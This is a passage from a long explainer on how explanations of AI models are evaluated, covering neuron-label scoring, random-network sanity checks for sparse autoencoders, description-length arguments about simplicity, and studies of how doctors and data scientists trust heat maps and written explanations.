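The label "dogs" misses 700 of the neuron's firings, so an accurate label would need an "or" to include whatever else the neuron fires on. It also covers 4,700 dogs that the neuron doesn't fire on, so an accurate label would need an "and" to specify what further property a dog must have.

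Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that asking people about the top inputs measures only recall. In their example of a neuron that fires on pets, the label "animals" has the same perfect recall as "pets", because every pet is an animal. Measuring only precision would miss labels that are too narrow, since "dogs" has the same precision as "pets".

They turn these weaknesses into two checks on the scores themselves. The Missing Labels Test takes a correct label and randomly removes half of the inputs it applies to. The Extra Labels Test adds random inputs until the label applies to twice as many. Both changes make the label worse, so a sound score should fall. For a label that starts out perfect, the results are:

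| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of its inputs missing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Twice as many inputs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Oikarinen and colleagues applied both tests to 18 scores, using real neurons from vision and language models as well as idealized ones. A score passed if it fell noticeably in more than 90 percent of cases in every version of the tests. Only five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity and two others that also balance recall against precision.

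Ordinary accuracy failed both tests because most neurons are inactive on most inputs. In the dog example, the label "dogs" makes 700 + 4,700 = 5,400 wrong predictions about a million pictures, so its accuracy is 99.5 percent. If no picture shows a unicorn, the label "unicorns" would make only 1,000 wrong predictions, and its accuracy would be 99.9 percent.

Another common shortcut, top-and-random sampling, tests a label on equal numbers of top inputs and random inputs. If researchers test "dogs" on the top 20 pictures and 20 random ones, there is a 90 percent chance that none of the random pictures shows a dog, so the label will usually separate the two groups perfectly despite its F1 of 0.10. In the Extra Labels Test on real neurons, the correlation fell in nearly every case with even sampling from all inputs, but in only 60 percent of cases with top-and-random sampling.

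They also tested the scores on neurons with known functions, such as those in a network's final layer, which each represent one output category. On a scale where 1 means that every correct label scores above every wrong one, correlation got 0.88 with even sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Raters who approve a label after seeing its best examples may therefore be judging those examples correctly, but they lack the examples that would show the label is wrong.

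### Longer labels that are less accurate

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that longer labels are not always better. Raters saw a label with 15 pictures and selected those that showed the concept, rather than giving an opinion of the label. The researchers then estimated how strongly these answers correlated with the neuron's activations across all inputs, not only those that activated it most.

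Having people check every picture would have cost about $600 per label. The researchers instead used importance sampling, which draws the most informative pictures more often and then gives them less weight to correct for this. They favored pictures that strongly activated the neuron and in which a cheap image model had detected the concept. A picture drawn ten times as often as it would be in an even draw counts a tenth as much in the result. Importance sampling cut the number of pictures they needed by a factor of about 30.

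The raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time, which matters a great deal when a concept is rare. Suppose 1 percent of pictures show the concept, and two raters both report seeing it in a particular picture. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the concept is there is

0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.31

The researchers used this calculation because a majority vote would count the concept as present when it is probably absent. In a second version, they replaced the fixed 1 percent with the image model's estimate for each picture.

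The study compared five labeling methods on 100 neurons in each of two vision networks. The averages below combine both versions of the calculation.

| Method | Source of the label | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | The listed concept that best fits the full range of activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | A model that matches images with text | 0.160 |
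| MAIA | A language model that can edit and generate test images | 0.125 |
| INVERT, limited to one concept | A category name from the image collection | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model's description of the top images | 0.120 |

MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect can produce detailed descriptions, yet they did no better than INVERT's category names and worse than the two leading methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is probably because the language models' descriptions varied more in quality and were often too specific, since they relied on the top images. In the dog example, a language model might write "golden retrievers on grass". Suppose this fits all of the top 20 pictures but only 40 of the 1,000 that activate the neuron, and 200 in the whole collection. Its recall is then 4 percent and its precision 20 percent, for an F1 of 0.07, which makes it even less accurate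 than the less detailed label "dogs".

This complicates the idea that people accept unfaithful explanations because they are simple. Here the simpler labels were often more faithful, and any preference for simplicity could hardly affect the scores because the raters judged pictures, not labels. The main problem seems to be that labels are based on too narrow a set of inputs, and adding detail to a label can make this worse.

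Longer labels can help when a method fits them to the full range of activations. In an automated test, Linear Explanations combined weighted concepts into labels such as "2.7 · dog + 1.5 · cat". With an average of just under two concepts per neuron, the correlation rose from 0.297 to 0.349 in one network. More concepts did not guarantee a better label, though. In the other network, a different method reached only 0.151 with 15 concepts per neuron, while Linear Explanations reached 0.241 with one.

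The human results have limits too. All the correlations are low, partly because of rating errors, so even the best single concept leaves most of a neuron's behavior unexplained. When the calculation left out the image model's estimates, Linear Explanations led Describe-and-Dissect by only 0.178 to 0.158 in one network. The researchers acknowledge that raters without specialist knowledge may favor simpler descriptions because they cannot recognize more complex concepts in a picture. They expect language models to do better on sparse autoencoder features, which are more likely to respond to a single concept.

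### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A label can be accurate about when a feature fires and still reveal nothing about what the network learned in training. One check is to apply the same procedure to a network with random weights. Leavitt and Morcos describe an earlier use of this check on heat maps. In that 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a model's weights with random ones, and many methods still produced nearly identical maps. The control resembles the random bar charts in the Airbnb experiment, except that here the model is random rather than the explanation.

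Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, with several random versions. The models came from the Pythia family and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. One random version had the weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. A third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. A Llama language model labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

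In many settings, the random networks scored similarly to the trained ones. The scores overlapped for the largest model, but the random networks scored noticeably lower for the smallest. The researchers also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different input each time. Scores then fell to about chance, which shows that the automated rater did not give everything a high score.

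A random network can do well because it processes its input consistently. The word "papers" always enters as the same numbers, and the random weights transform them in the same way each time, so a feature can respond to that word alone. Other features in the random networks responded to "small" or "tasks". A label that names the word correctly describes when the feature fires, but it isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

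Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which Sinha and colleagues used for heat maps. Here, entropy is low when a feature responds to only a few different tokens. Features from the random networks generally had lower entropy than those from the trained ones. Entropy also rose in the later layers of the trained networks, where researchers expect more abstract concepts, but not in those of the random networks. Random features that responded to more varied tokens tended to get lower scores. Only the trained network had features that responded to many different tokens and still got high scores, a difference that the average score doesn't show.

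Some of the labels were more complicated than the features they described. In one random network, the top examples for a feature were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the active token in each was "Stark". The language model labeled the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A language model can therefore err by inventing an abstract concept as well as by oversimplifying.

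People who work with sparse autoencoders accepted the result but disputed its implications. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters blamed the scoring method. They argued that single-token features are the easiest to label, and they expected features from trained networks to be much better on closer inspection. One commenter argued that no autoencoder would find a feature that tracked a token's position in the text, as one known feature did, in a random network.

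In their discussion, Heap and colleagues also quote Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, which had already included a random-weights control on a small, one-layer model. The Anthropic researchers found many single-token features in the random model but could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the token distribution alone. Heap and colleagues note that automated scores differed clearly between random and trained networks in that study, which fits their own finding that the gap is wider in small models.

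These replies are largely compatible with the paper. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders have captured information from trained networks. They state that they are not claiming autoencoders fail to do so.

### Making part of the autoencoder random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder. The encoder determines when each feature fires, and the decoder gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the original activations. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the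 same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features from each autoencoder, using up to 15 top passages per feature. It then used each label to sort 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. For one common design, the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and the mildly restricted one averaged 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7.

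The restricted decoder's high score is less surprising given that GPT-4o-mini saw only which passages activated a feature, and the encoder, which determines this, was free to learn. The decoder could also learn a good deal. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and reach 0.6 with an unrelated direction that it has learned. The frozen encoder is a stricter test of whether random features can get good labels, and most of its features did not. It is also the closest match to the random directions in BERT, where annotators found patterns 82 percent of the time, but the comparison is loose because the annotators looked only at the top ten sentences, while GPT-4o-mini had to classify weaker activations too.

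Korznikov and colleagues also compared the autoencoders on tasks that do not involve labels, running 30 statistical comparisons per task between a fully trained autoencoder and a partly frozen one. Full training was significantly better at rebuilding the activations in all 30 comparisons, at picking out a known concept with a single feature in 21, and at changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others in 20. The label scores came from a single training run, so there is no such significance test for them.

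A further experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in these activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations well without finding the right features.

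One objection is that features might be meaningful in groups but not individually. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time. When the team used five features at once to identify a concept, the best partly frozen versions still came within 3 to 8 percent of the fully trained ones. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

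### What automated raters reward

Neither of these studies asked people to rate the labels, so neither shows that people would like labels from random networks as much as those from trained ones. The BERT experiment is better evidence about people, and it suggests that they can be misled in a similar way. Researchers sometimes check an automated rater against human annotators, as in *ScopeSAE*, but agreement is reassuring only if the annotators can tell meaningful features from random ones. The BERT annotators could not do so from the top sentences.

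Average scores favor simple features because a feature that fires on a single word is easier to predict than one that fires on an abstract idea. Its label therefore deserves a high score for predicting when the feature fires. People favored one alien disease over two for a different reason. But the average does not measure how much of the network's learned structure the labels capture, and they may capture little of it. A high score also does not show that a label helps anyone predict the model's behavior.

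Automated raters can also be sensitive to wording. Van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels without changing their meaning and measured how much of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between features. The share was only about a quarter for fuzzing, compared with between 65 and 93 percent for simulation, detection and a fourth method. Easier wording can similarly change people's judgments of an explanation, although the experiment does not show that automated raters prefer easier wording.

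Choosing different example passages at random had an even larger effect on most of the scores. The ten features that scored highest with one set of passages often overlapped with the top ten from another set no more than expected by chance. Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoder designs, but the design accounted for at most 11 percent of the variation. Averages over many features were more stable, so this instability does not undermine the comparison by Heap and colleagues, who also got similar results with detection.

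A rater can even earn a high fuzzing score without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that collects feature labels. The software that built these tests usually marked more tokens in the wrong examples than in the right ones. A rule that counted the marks classified 97 percent of the examples correctly, averaged over right and wrong ones, compared with 84 percent for the language models that read the labels. The rule required the number of marks in the wrong examples as an input, but a version without that information still reached about 90 percent.

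The language models do not seem to have used this trick, and Chen found no evidence that the trick had put features in the wrong order. One automated rater was using the labels, since on passages without such clues its predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it read the correct label and 0.01 when it read another feature's label. Chen recommends that researchers report every score next to the best score possible without reading the label.

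Some researchers now include a random control from the start. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts inside networks that solve equations. For each equation, the researchers ran the same analysis on five untrained networks and on networks trained for other equations. A result counted only if it exceeded 95 percent of the results from these controls. They rejected a control that shuffles a concept's values across the measurement points. Shuffling makes a smooth pattern jagged, so every smooth concept in their data beat that control easily.

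## When simplicity is a good sign, and how to charge for complexity

Random controls can show that an explanation carries no information, but not how detailed an informative explanation should be. If two explanations fit a network's behavior equally well, we have good reasons to prefer the simpler one.

One reason simplicity can be a good sign is that most long hypotheses must have a low prior, or starting, probability. There are 1,024 possible descriptions ten bits long (a bit is a single 0 or 1) and more than a million that are twenty bits long. The probabilities of rival hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1, so most of the long ones must get a tiny share. A common convention gives a hypothesis of L bits a prior probability of 2^−L, which halves with every added bit. By that measure, the fourfold bias that Lombrozo found is equivalent to an extra two-bit penalty for the second disease,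 even though the base rates had already accounted for how often the two diseases occur together.

### Paying for a rule and for its exceptions

The minimum description length principle adds the length of an explanation to the length of the errors it leaves:

total length = L(H) − log₂ P(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis H. D is the data, which for an explanation of a network are the network's outputs. The second term is the number of bits needed to specify those outputs once H is known. If the prior probability of H is 2^−L(H), the hypothesis with the smallest total is also the most probable by Bayes' theorem.

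Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe the principle as a message from Alice to Bob. Suppose both have the same 1,024 reviews, but only Alice knows how the film-review program labeled them. She could send Bob one bit per review, or she could send a rule that imitates the program and a list of the reviews where the rule is wrong. Identifying one review takes 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. In this invented example, each condition in a rule, such as "contains the word 'Iran'", takes 20 bits.

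| Message | Length of the rule | Exceptions | Length of the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with 2 conditions | 40 | 64 | 640 | 680 |
| Rule with 8 conditions | 160 | 16 | 160 | 320 |
| Rule with 30 conditions | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Every label, without a rule | 0 | – | – | 1,024 |

The rule with eight conditions gives the shortest total description. Its six additional conditions take 120 bits to state and remove 480 bits of exceptions. The next 22 conditions take 440 bits and remove only 160. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that the formula penalizes complex models unless they make the data shorter to describe.

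The best length also depends on the amount of evidence. With 128 reviews and the same error rates, identifying a review takes 7 bits. Describing the short rule and its 8 errors then takes 40 + 8 × 7 = 96 bits, while describing the rule with eight conditions and its 2 errors takes 160 + 2 × 7 = 174 bits. Someone who has tested a network on only a few inputs therefore has good reason to offer a short explanation and lengthen it as more results come in.

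Short rules that match the program on a sample of reviews also tend to match it on new ones. A rule that disagrees with the program on a tenth of all reviews has a chance of 0.9^1024, or about 2^−156, of matching it on 1,024 randomly chosen reviews. There are at most 2^40 rules of 40 bits, so the chance that at least one bad rule among them matches on all 1,024 is at most 2^40 × 2^−156 = 2^−116. For rules of 600 bits, the same calculation gives a bound of 2^444, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The argument requires fixing the language of the rules before looking at the labels, because otherwise someone could invent a short name for a complicated rule afterward.

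Yang and colleagues apply this reasoning to networks themselves. They train a network on larger and larger portions of a dataset, add up its errors in predicting the labels in each new portion, and subtract the finished network's errors on the same labels. The difference is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe what the network learned. On two standard image collections, it correlated above 0.9 with the network's error on new images. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether such reasoning holds for networks with far more weights than they need. Even if it does, the result concerns the simplicity of a network, not of an explanation of it, and a network that is simple by this measure can still be much too complex to describe in a paragraph.

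### When the network is too complex for a short explanation

A short explanation deserves to be favored only if it leaves few errors, and a complicated network may have no such explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, and proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

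Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect this limit to how well an AI performs. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, they prove that

−log Q(y | x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y | x)

where Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives to the right output y for the input x, and C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer work out Q, and −log Q more bits are then enough to pick out y. Together they are one way of producing y from x, so they cannot be much shorter than the shortest way. If C is 1,000 bits and the AI gives the right output a probability of 1/8, which corresponds to 3 bits, the explanation needs nearly 1,000 bits for that input alone.

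Suzuki and Wang conclude that people who want a capable AI and a readable explanation should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter for their purpose. But complete faithfulness is a strict standard here, because the explanation has to reproduce every output probability to any desired precision. The theorem does not show how much faithfulness a short explanation must lose, and in practice nobody can calculate C for a complicated task.

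A small loss of faithfulness can make an explanation much shorter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model into simple parts and looks for the few that each input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue that leaving out parts with very little influence is usually worthwhile, because the shorter description still predicts the model's behavior in almost every case that matters.

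They also describe a decomposition that is short on every training input but reveals nothing about how the network works. It has a separate part for each training input, and that part produces the network's output by itself, so each explanation has one part and no errors. But together the parts are a lookup table, which anyone could build without looking inside the network and which would fail on new inputs. Counting the whole collection of parts, and not only the one in use, would show how long this explanation really is.

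As a different safeguard, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay about the same when they remove any combination of the parts that an input supposedly doesn't need. Made-up parts fail this test because they interfere with one another. Their own decomposition only partly passes. A search of about 20 steps for the most damaging combination moved the output 0.83 away from the original on a standard measure of divergence, and a search of 320 steps moved it 40.2.

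### When raters see only the length

Raters who cannot compare an explanation with the network can see the explanation's length, L(H), but not its errors. If they reward brevity, they will prefer the example's two-condition rule, at 40 bits, to the eight-condition rule, at 160 bits, even though the shorter rule has four times as many exceptions. If developers tune tools to such ratings, the tools will increasingly produce short, wrong explanations, as Herman warned.

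*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) points out that research on why people value simple explanations assumes the explanations are true, whereas explanations of AI models are often approximations. In the planet Zorg study, for example, participants who preferred fewer causes could never end up with a diagnosis that left a symptom unexplained.

In *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, Sinha and colleagues found that simple explanations can also appear for inputs that people find complex to label, so a simple heat map isn't a sign that the model had an easy case.

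### Simplicity as a route to trust or a sign of truth

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI* that AI researchers should learn from psychology. They checked a workshop's reading list and found that only a handful of its 17 papers on explainable AI cited relevant research on human explanation. One finding they recommended was that people prefer explanations with few causes. They suggested that if the main goal is trust, a simpler explanation that people are more likely to understand and accept may be more useful, and that researchers should add simplicity to their criteria.

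This advice is sound only when the explanation deserves the trust. A developer who followed the advice without measuring faithfulness could persuade people to accept a bad model, as the misleading explanations of the bail program did.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, value simplicity as a sign of truth instead. Their framework is for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for causal explanations of how networks work inside. It collects properties that philosophers of science have treated as reasons to believe a theory. For choosing between explanations, it gives most weight to simplicity, success in predicting new data and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

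log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability of the data given the explanation. This is the description-length formula with its sign reversed.

Simplicity is only one of several virtues in this framework, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi show why it is needed. A complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input is accurate, causal and testable, but it is a poor explanation because it compresses nothing. Similarly, they argue that conspiracy theories can explain odd facts that the official story leaves out, but only by adding one special assumption after another.

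They also warn that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with three of its 65,536 features, and another uses four of its 1,024. The first description is simpler if we count features. But naming a feature takes 16 bits in the first autoencoder and 10 in the second, so the first description takes 48 bits and the second takes 40, not counting the bits needed for each feature's strength. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that penalizing bits instead of active features gave researchers a principled way to decide how many features an autoencoder should have.

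Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility at all, because readers want to understand how a program reached its decision, and a tool designed to convince them the decision was right serves a different goal. They call this an ethical issue. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also warns that plausibility scores can penalize a faithful explanation of a model that works in an unexpected way.

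Others defend a limited role for plausibility. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) proposes changing the model rather than the explanation tool. For the film-review program, this would mean training it to rely on "disappointed" instead of "Iran", rather than producing a heat map that hides its reliance on "Iran". *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further, arguing that users may benefit more from explanations that are plausible in their context than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm. But one expert it quotes warned that a false explanation could be more deadly in critical medical uses.

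The objections to plausibility don't apply to penalizing length, because an explanation's length in bits can be measured without asking people whether they find it convincing. A short explanation can also be implausible. "The program reacted to 'Iran'" is shorter than "The program reacted to 'disappointed'", but most readers would find it harder to believe.

### Reporting faithfulness at each level of complexity

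A single total doesn't show how much accuracy each simplification loses. It also fixes the weight of length relative to errors, which may not suit every reader. Researchers can instead plot faithfulness against complexity. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) cites a proposal to judge tools by how they behave along the whole curve from the most interpretable explanation to the most complete one. An explanation belongs on the curve, or Pareto frontier, if no other is both simpler and more faithful.

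Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that one decomposition could eventually supply the whole curve, from a short description of only the most important parts to a long one that fully recovers the model's performance. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose a measure of one point on the curve. Their measure, effective complexity, is the smallest number of top-ranked inputs that someone must hold fixed to keep the expected error below a chosen limit while the rest vary.

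Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured what each simplification costs for formulas that predict loan defaults and fraud. Each formula multiplies together facts about a case, each raised to some power. Because the formula is itself the predictive model, they could simplify it and measure exactly what was lost. They compared four simpler forms:

- The pruned equation keeps only the facts with the largest powers, which for loans reduced 42 facts to about seven.
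- The directional rule keeps the direction of each fact's effect but not its strength, as in "predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low" and so on.
- The scorecard turns each fact into a yes-or-no condition worth between one and five points.
- The tally counts how many of these conditions hold.

| Form | Performance, loans | Agreement with full formula, loans | Performance, fraud | Agreement with full formula, fraud |
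|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.647 | 1.000 |
| Pruned equation | 0.885 | 0.846 | 0.647 | 0.845 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.568 | 0.639 | 0.831 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.206 | 0.333 | 0.670 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.196 | 0.291 | 0.656 |

The performance score is higher when the rare bad cases are ranked above the others, and a random ranking would score about 0.1. Agreement measures how consistently a form orders pairs of cases as the full formula does, where 1 means always and 0 means no relation.

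Dropping most of the facts about loans reduced performance by almost nothing, while turning the remaining ones into yes-or-no conditions reduced it by more than half. All four simpler forms use the same facts, so counting causes would rate them as equally simple, and a plot against the number of facts would not show the differences between them. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines complexity as the mental effort an explanation takes, but finds that the formulas in use all measure some kind of size.

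A simplified rule can also predict well without being faithful. On a third dataset, of credit defaults, the directional rule performed as well as the full formula (0.381 against 0.380), but its agreement with that formula was only 0.744. One of the fraud formulas raised the number of accounts sharing an internet address to the power 0.56 and an indicator of the person's sex to the power 0.01, so sex hardly mattered. The directional rule lists both without their exponents, and the tally flags a case only if every condition holds, including the one about sex. A reader who took either rule as an explanation of the original formula would greatly overestimate the role of sex.

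Lumadjeng and colleagues then asked people to rate how easy the four simpler forms were to understand and to choose one for practical use. The analysis covered 14 people with a background in finance or risk and 20 AI researchers, none of whom saw the performance figures. Respondents found the directional rule, scorecard and tally easier than the pruned equation. The forms differed more in how easy they felt than in whether people could read them, since respondents answered a basic comprehension question correctly 92 to 100 percent of the time for every form.

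| Preferred for practical use | Finance and risk staff | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |

The AI researchers thus mostly chose the forms that performed worst and agreed least with the original formula. They might have chosen differently if they had seen the figures. Lumadjeng and colleagues plotted the gain in perceived ease against the loss in performance, and found that the directional rule made explanations seem substantially easier while losing much less performance than the scorecard or tally.

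The sample was small, and people stated preferences without making real decisions. The scorecards also split each fact at its median, so better cutoffs might have lost less. But the difference between the two groups is still a reason to publish the whole curve, because a developer who picks one point for everyone may pick the form that other developers like.

Developers can sometimes estimate the loss before they simplify. Lumadjeng and colleagues derived a formula that predicts the directional rule's agreement from the original powers and the correlations between the facts. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.017 on three datasets, but by 0.236 on the fraud data, where many cases had tied scores.

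## Whether expert panels do better

One response to unreliable ratings is to ask experts. Experts were less easily swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, and finance and risk staff mostly chose a more accurate simplified formula than AI researchers did. But judging an explanation of a medical AI model, for instance, takes two kinds of knowledge. A radiologist knows what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray and can tell whether a heat map highlights the right part of the lung. An interpretability researcher knows how heat-map software works and how it fails. Neither the radiologist nor the researcher knows in advance what the model responded to.

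Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) note in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* that most studies still score a medical heat map by how much it overlaps with the region a doctor would mark. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to scoring highlighted words against human annotations applies here too.

### Doctors, students and butterflies

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested how knowing the subject changes what people look for in an explanation. They gave 22 doctors and 22 computer science students three tasks: telling male monarch butterflies from females, telling monarchs from a similar species, and telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers taught only the students to tell the sexes apart, which made the students the experts on that task. They taught both groups to tell the species apart,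 so both were experts on the second task. They taught neither group about X-rays, so the doctors were the experts on the third.

Each task had four images. Participants classified each image themselves, then saw an explanation of a model's prediction, made up of a heat map and an "F-score" for faithfulness. This score, which is unrelated to the F1 score for neuron labels, is the share of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation, treated as a small model, gives about the same output as the real model.

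The study used fictional models. The researchers drew heat maps that highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and paired each kind with an F-score near 0.95 or near 0.05. They told participants that every model was 97 percent accurate and that each image involved a different model. Participants then chose one of five answers, from rejecting the model (−2) to recommending it (2).

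The table shows how much the average answer changed when only one of the explanation's two parts changed. Asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant after correcting for the study's 36 tests.

| Group and task | Relevant region instead of irrelevant, high F-score | Relevant region instead of irrelevant, low F-score | High F-score instead of low, relevant region | High F-score instead of low, irrelevant region |
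|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, butterfly sexes (experts) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Doctors, butterfly sexes (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Experts trusted models whose heat maps agreed with what they knew. The highlighted region significantly affected trust in all eight comparisons involving experts, including four on butterfly species. The F-score had no significant effect in any of them. One doctor wrote that the heat map was "more important than any F value stats". A short lesson about butterflies was enough to produce the same pattern.

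The evidence that laypeople's answers track faithfulness is much weaker. The F-score made a significant difference in only one of their four comparisons, and in neither of the two on X-rays. When the heat map highlighted the relevant part of the X-ray, a high F-score raised the doctors' answers more than the students' (0.82 against 0.32), but neither increase was significant.

Some of the expert responses in the table are reasonable, because the doctors were asked whether they would recommend the model, not whether the explanation was good. If a faithful heat map highlights the wrong part of the lung, the model probably relies on something irrelevant, and a doctor should reject the model. But a heat map with an F-score of 0.05 gives almost no evidence about the model, so the region it highlights should hardly matter. The doctors' answers still differed by 1.11 points depending on the region,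 which is the clearest sign in the data of bias.

The groups were small, and the explanations were more extreme than real ones. Real explanations also rarely come with a faithfulness score that a layperson can read. Without one, the students would have had little basis for judging whether an explanation was faithful.

### Medically correct explanations of wrong diagnoses

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) measured how explanations affect clinical decisions. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, most of them not specialists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was definitely, maybe or not present. The AI was right in 70 percent of cases. Participants saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.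 They believed they were using four different AI models, but the same image classifier made all the suggestions.

Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues stress that clinical correctness is different from faithfulness. A text can correctly describe a shadow on the lung even if the shadow did not influence the AI's suggestion.

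Participants liked the text explanations best. About 78 percent ranked the AI with text first or second out of four, compared with 23 percent for the AI with heat maps. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17 percent less accurate. But across all cases, the type of explanation did not significantly affect how often participants were right. When the AI was wrong, they did worse with text alone than with heat maps (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points).

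A panel that approved text explanations for their medical content would have approved the ones that misled doctors most. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it if they saw an explanation that the radiologists had rated in the upper half for clinical correctness than if they saw no explanation. In one case with highly rated explanations, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs.

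The radiologists' ratings were of some use. In cases where a right suggestion had a highly rated explanation or a wrong one had a poorly rated explanation, participants who saw both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. But doctors cannot know in advance whether a case is of this kind, because they do not know whether the AI is right.

Specialists may face the same problem. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, asked six radiologists, four of them with over nine years of experience, to judge whether 36 lung nodules were malignant. The AI misclassified half of the nodules. It gave its prediction alone, with scores for features radiologists use, such as the nodule's roundness, or with both scores and example images. Five of the six radiologists found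 the scores helpful. Of the three formats, the one with both scores and images led to the highest accuracy when the AI was right and the lowest when it was wrong. The radiologists' confidence in its wrong predictions also tended to rise with this format.

This is weak evidence by itself, since only six people took part and each level of explanation was tested on a different set of 12 cases. The radiologists also worked from flat images instead of their usual three-dimensional scans, which may have made them more willing to follow the AI.

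Subject knowledge can also make an explanation unnecessary. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who knew how to solve a problem judged an AI's answer best when they saw only the answer, while people who could not solve it did better with explanations. Experts can check the answer against their own knowledge, but this doesn't show whether the explanation describes how the AI reached it.

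### People who know the tools

One might expect data scientists to read explanations more critically, since they build and test AI models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with census data and a model that predicted whether people had high incomes. Each used either SHAP, the feature attribution method from the Airbnb experiment, or a tool that displayed a generalized additive model, which is easy to plot because it adds up a separate contribution from each fact.

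The researchers had planted six common problems. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Participants found 2.5 of the six on average, and only four people noticed the age problem. One participant saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used.

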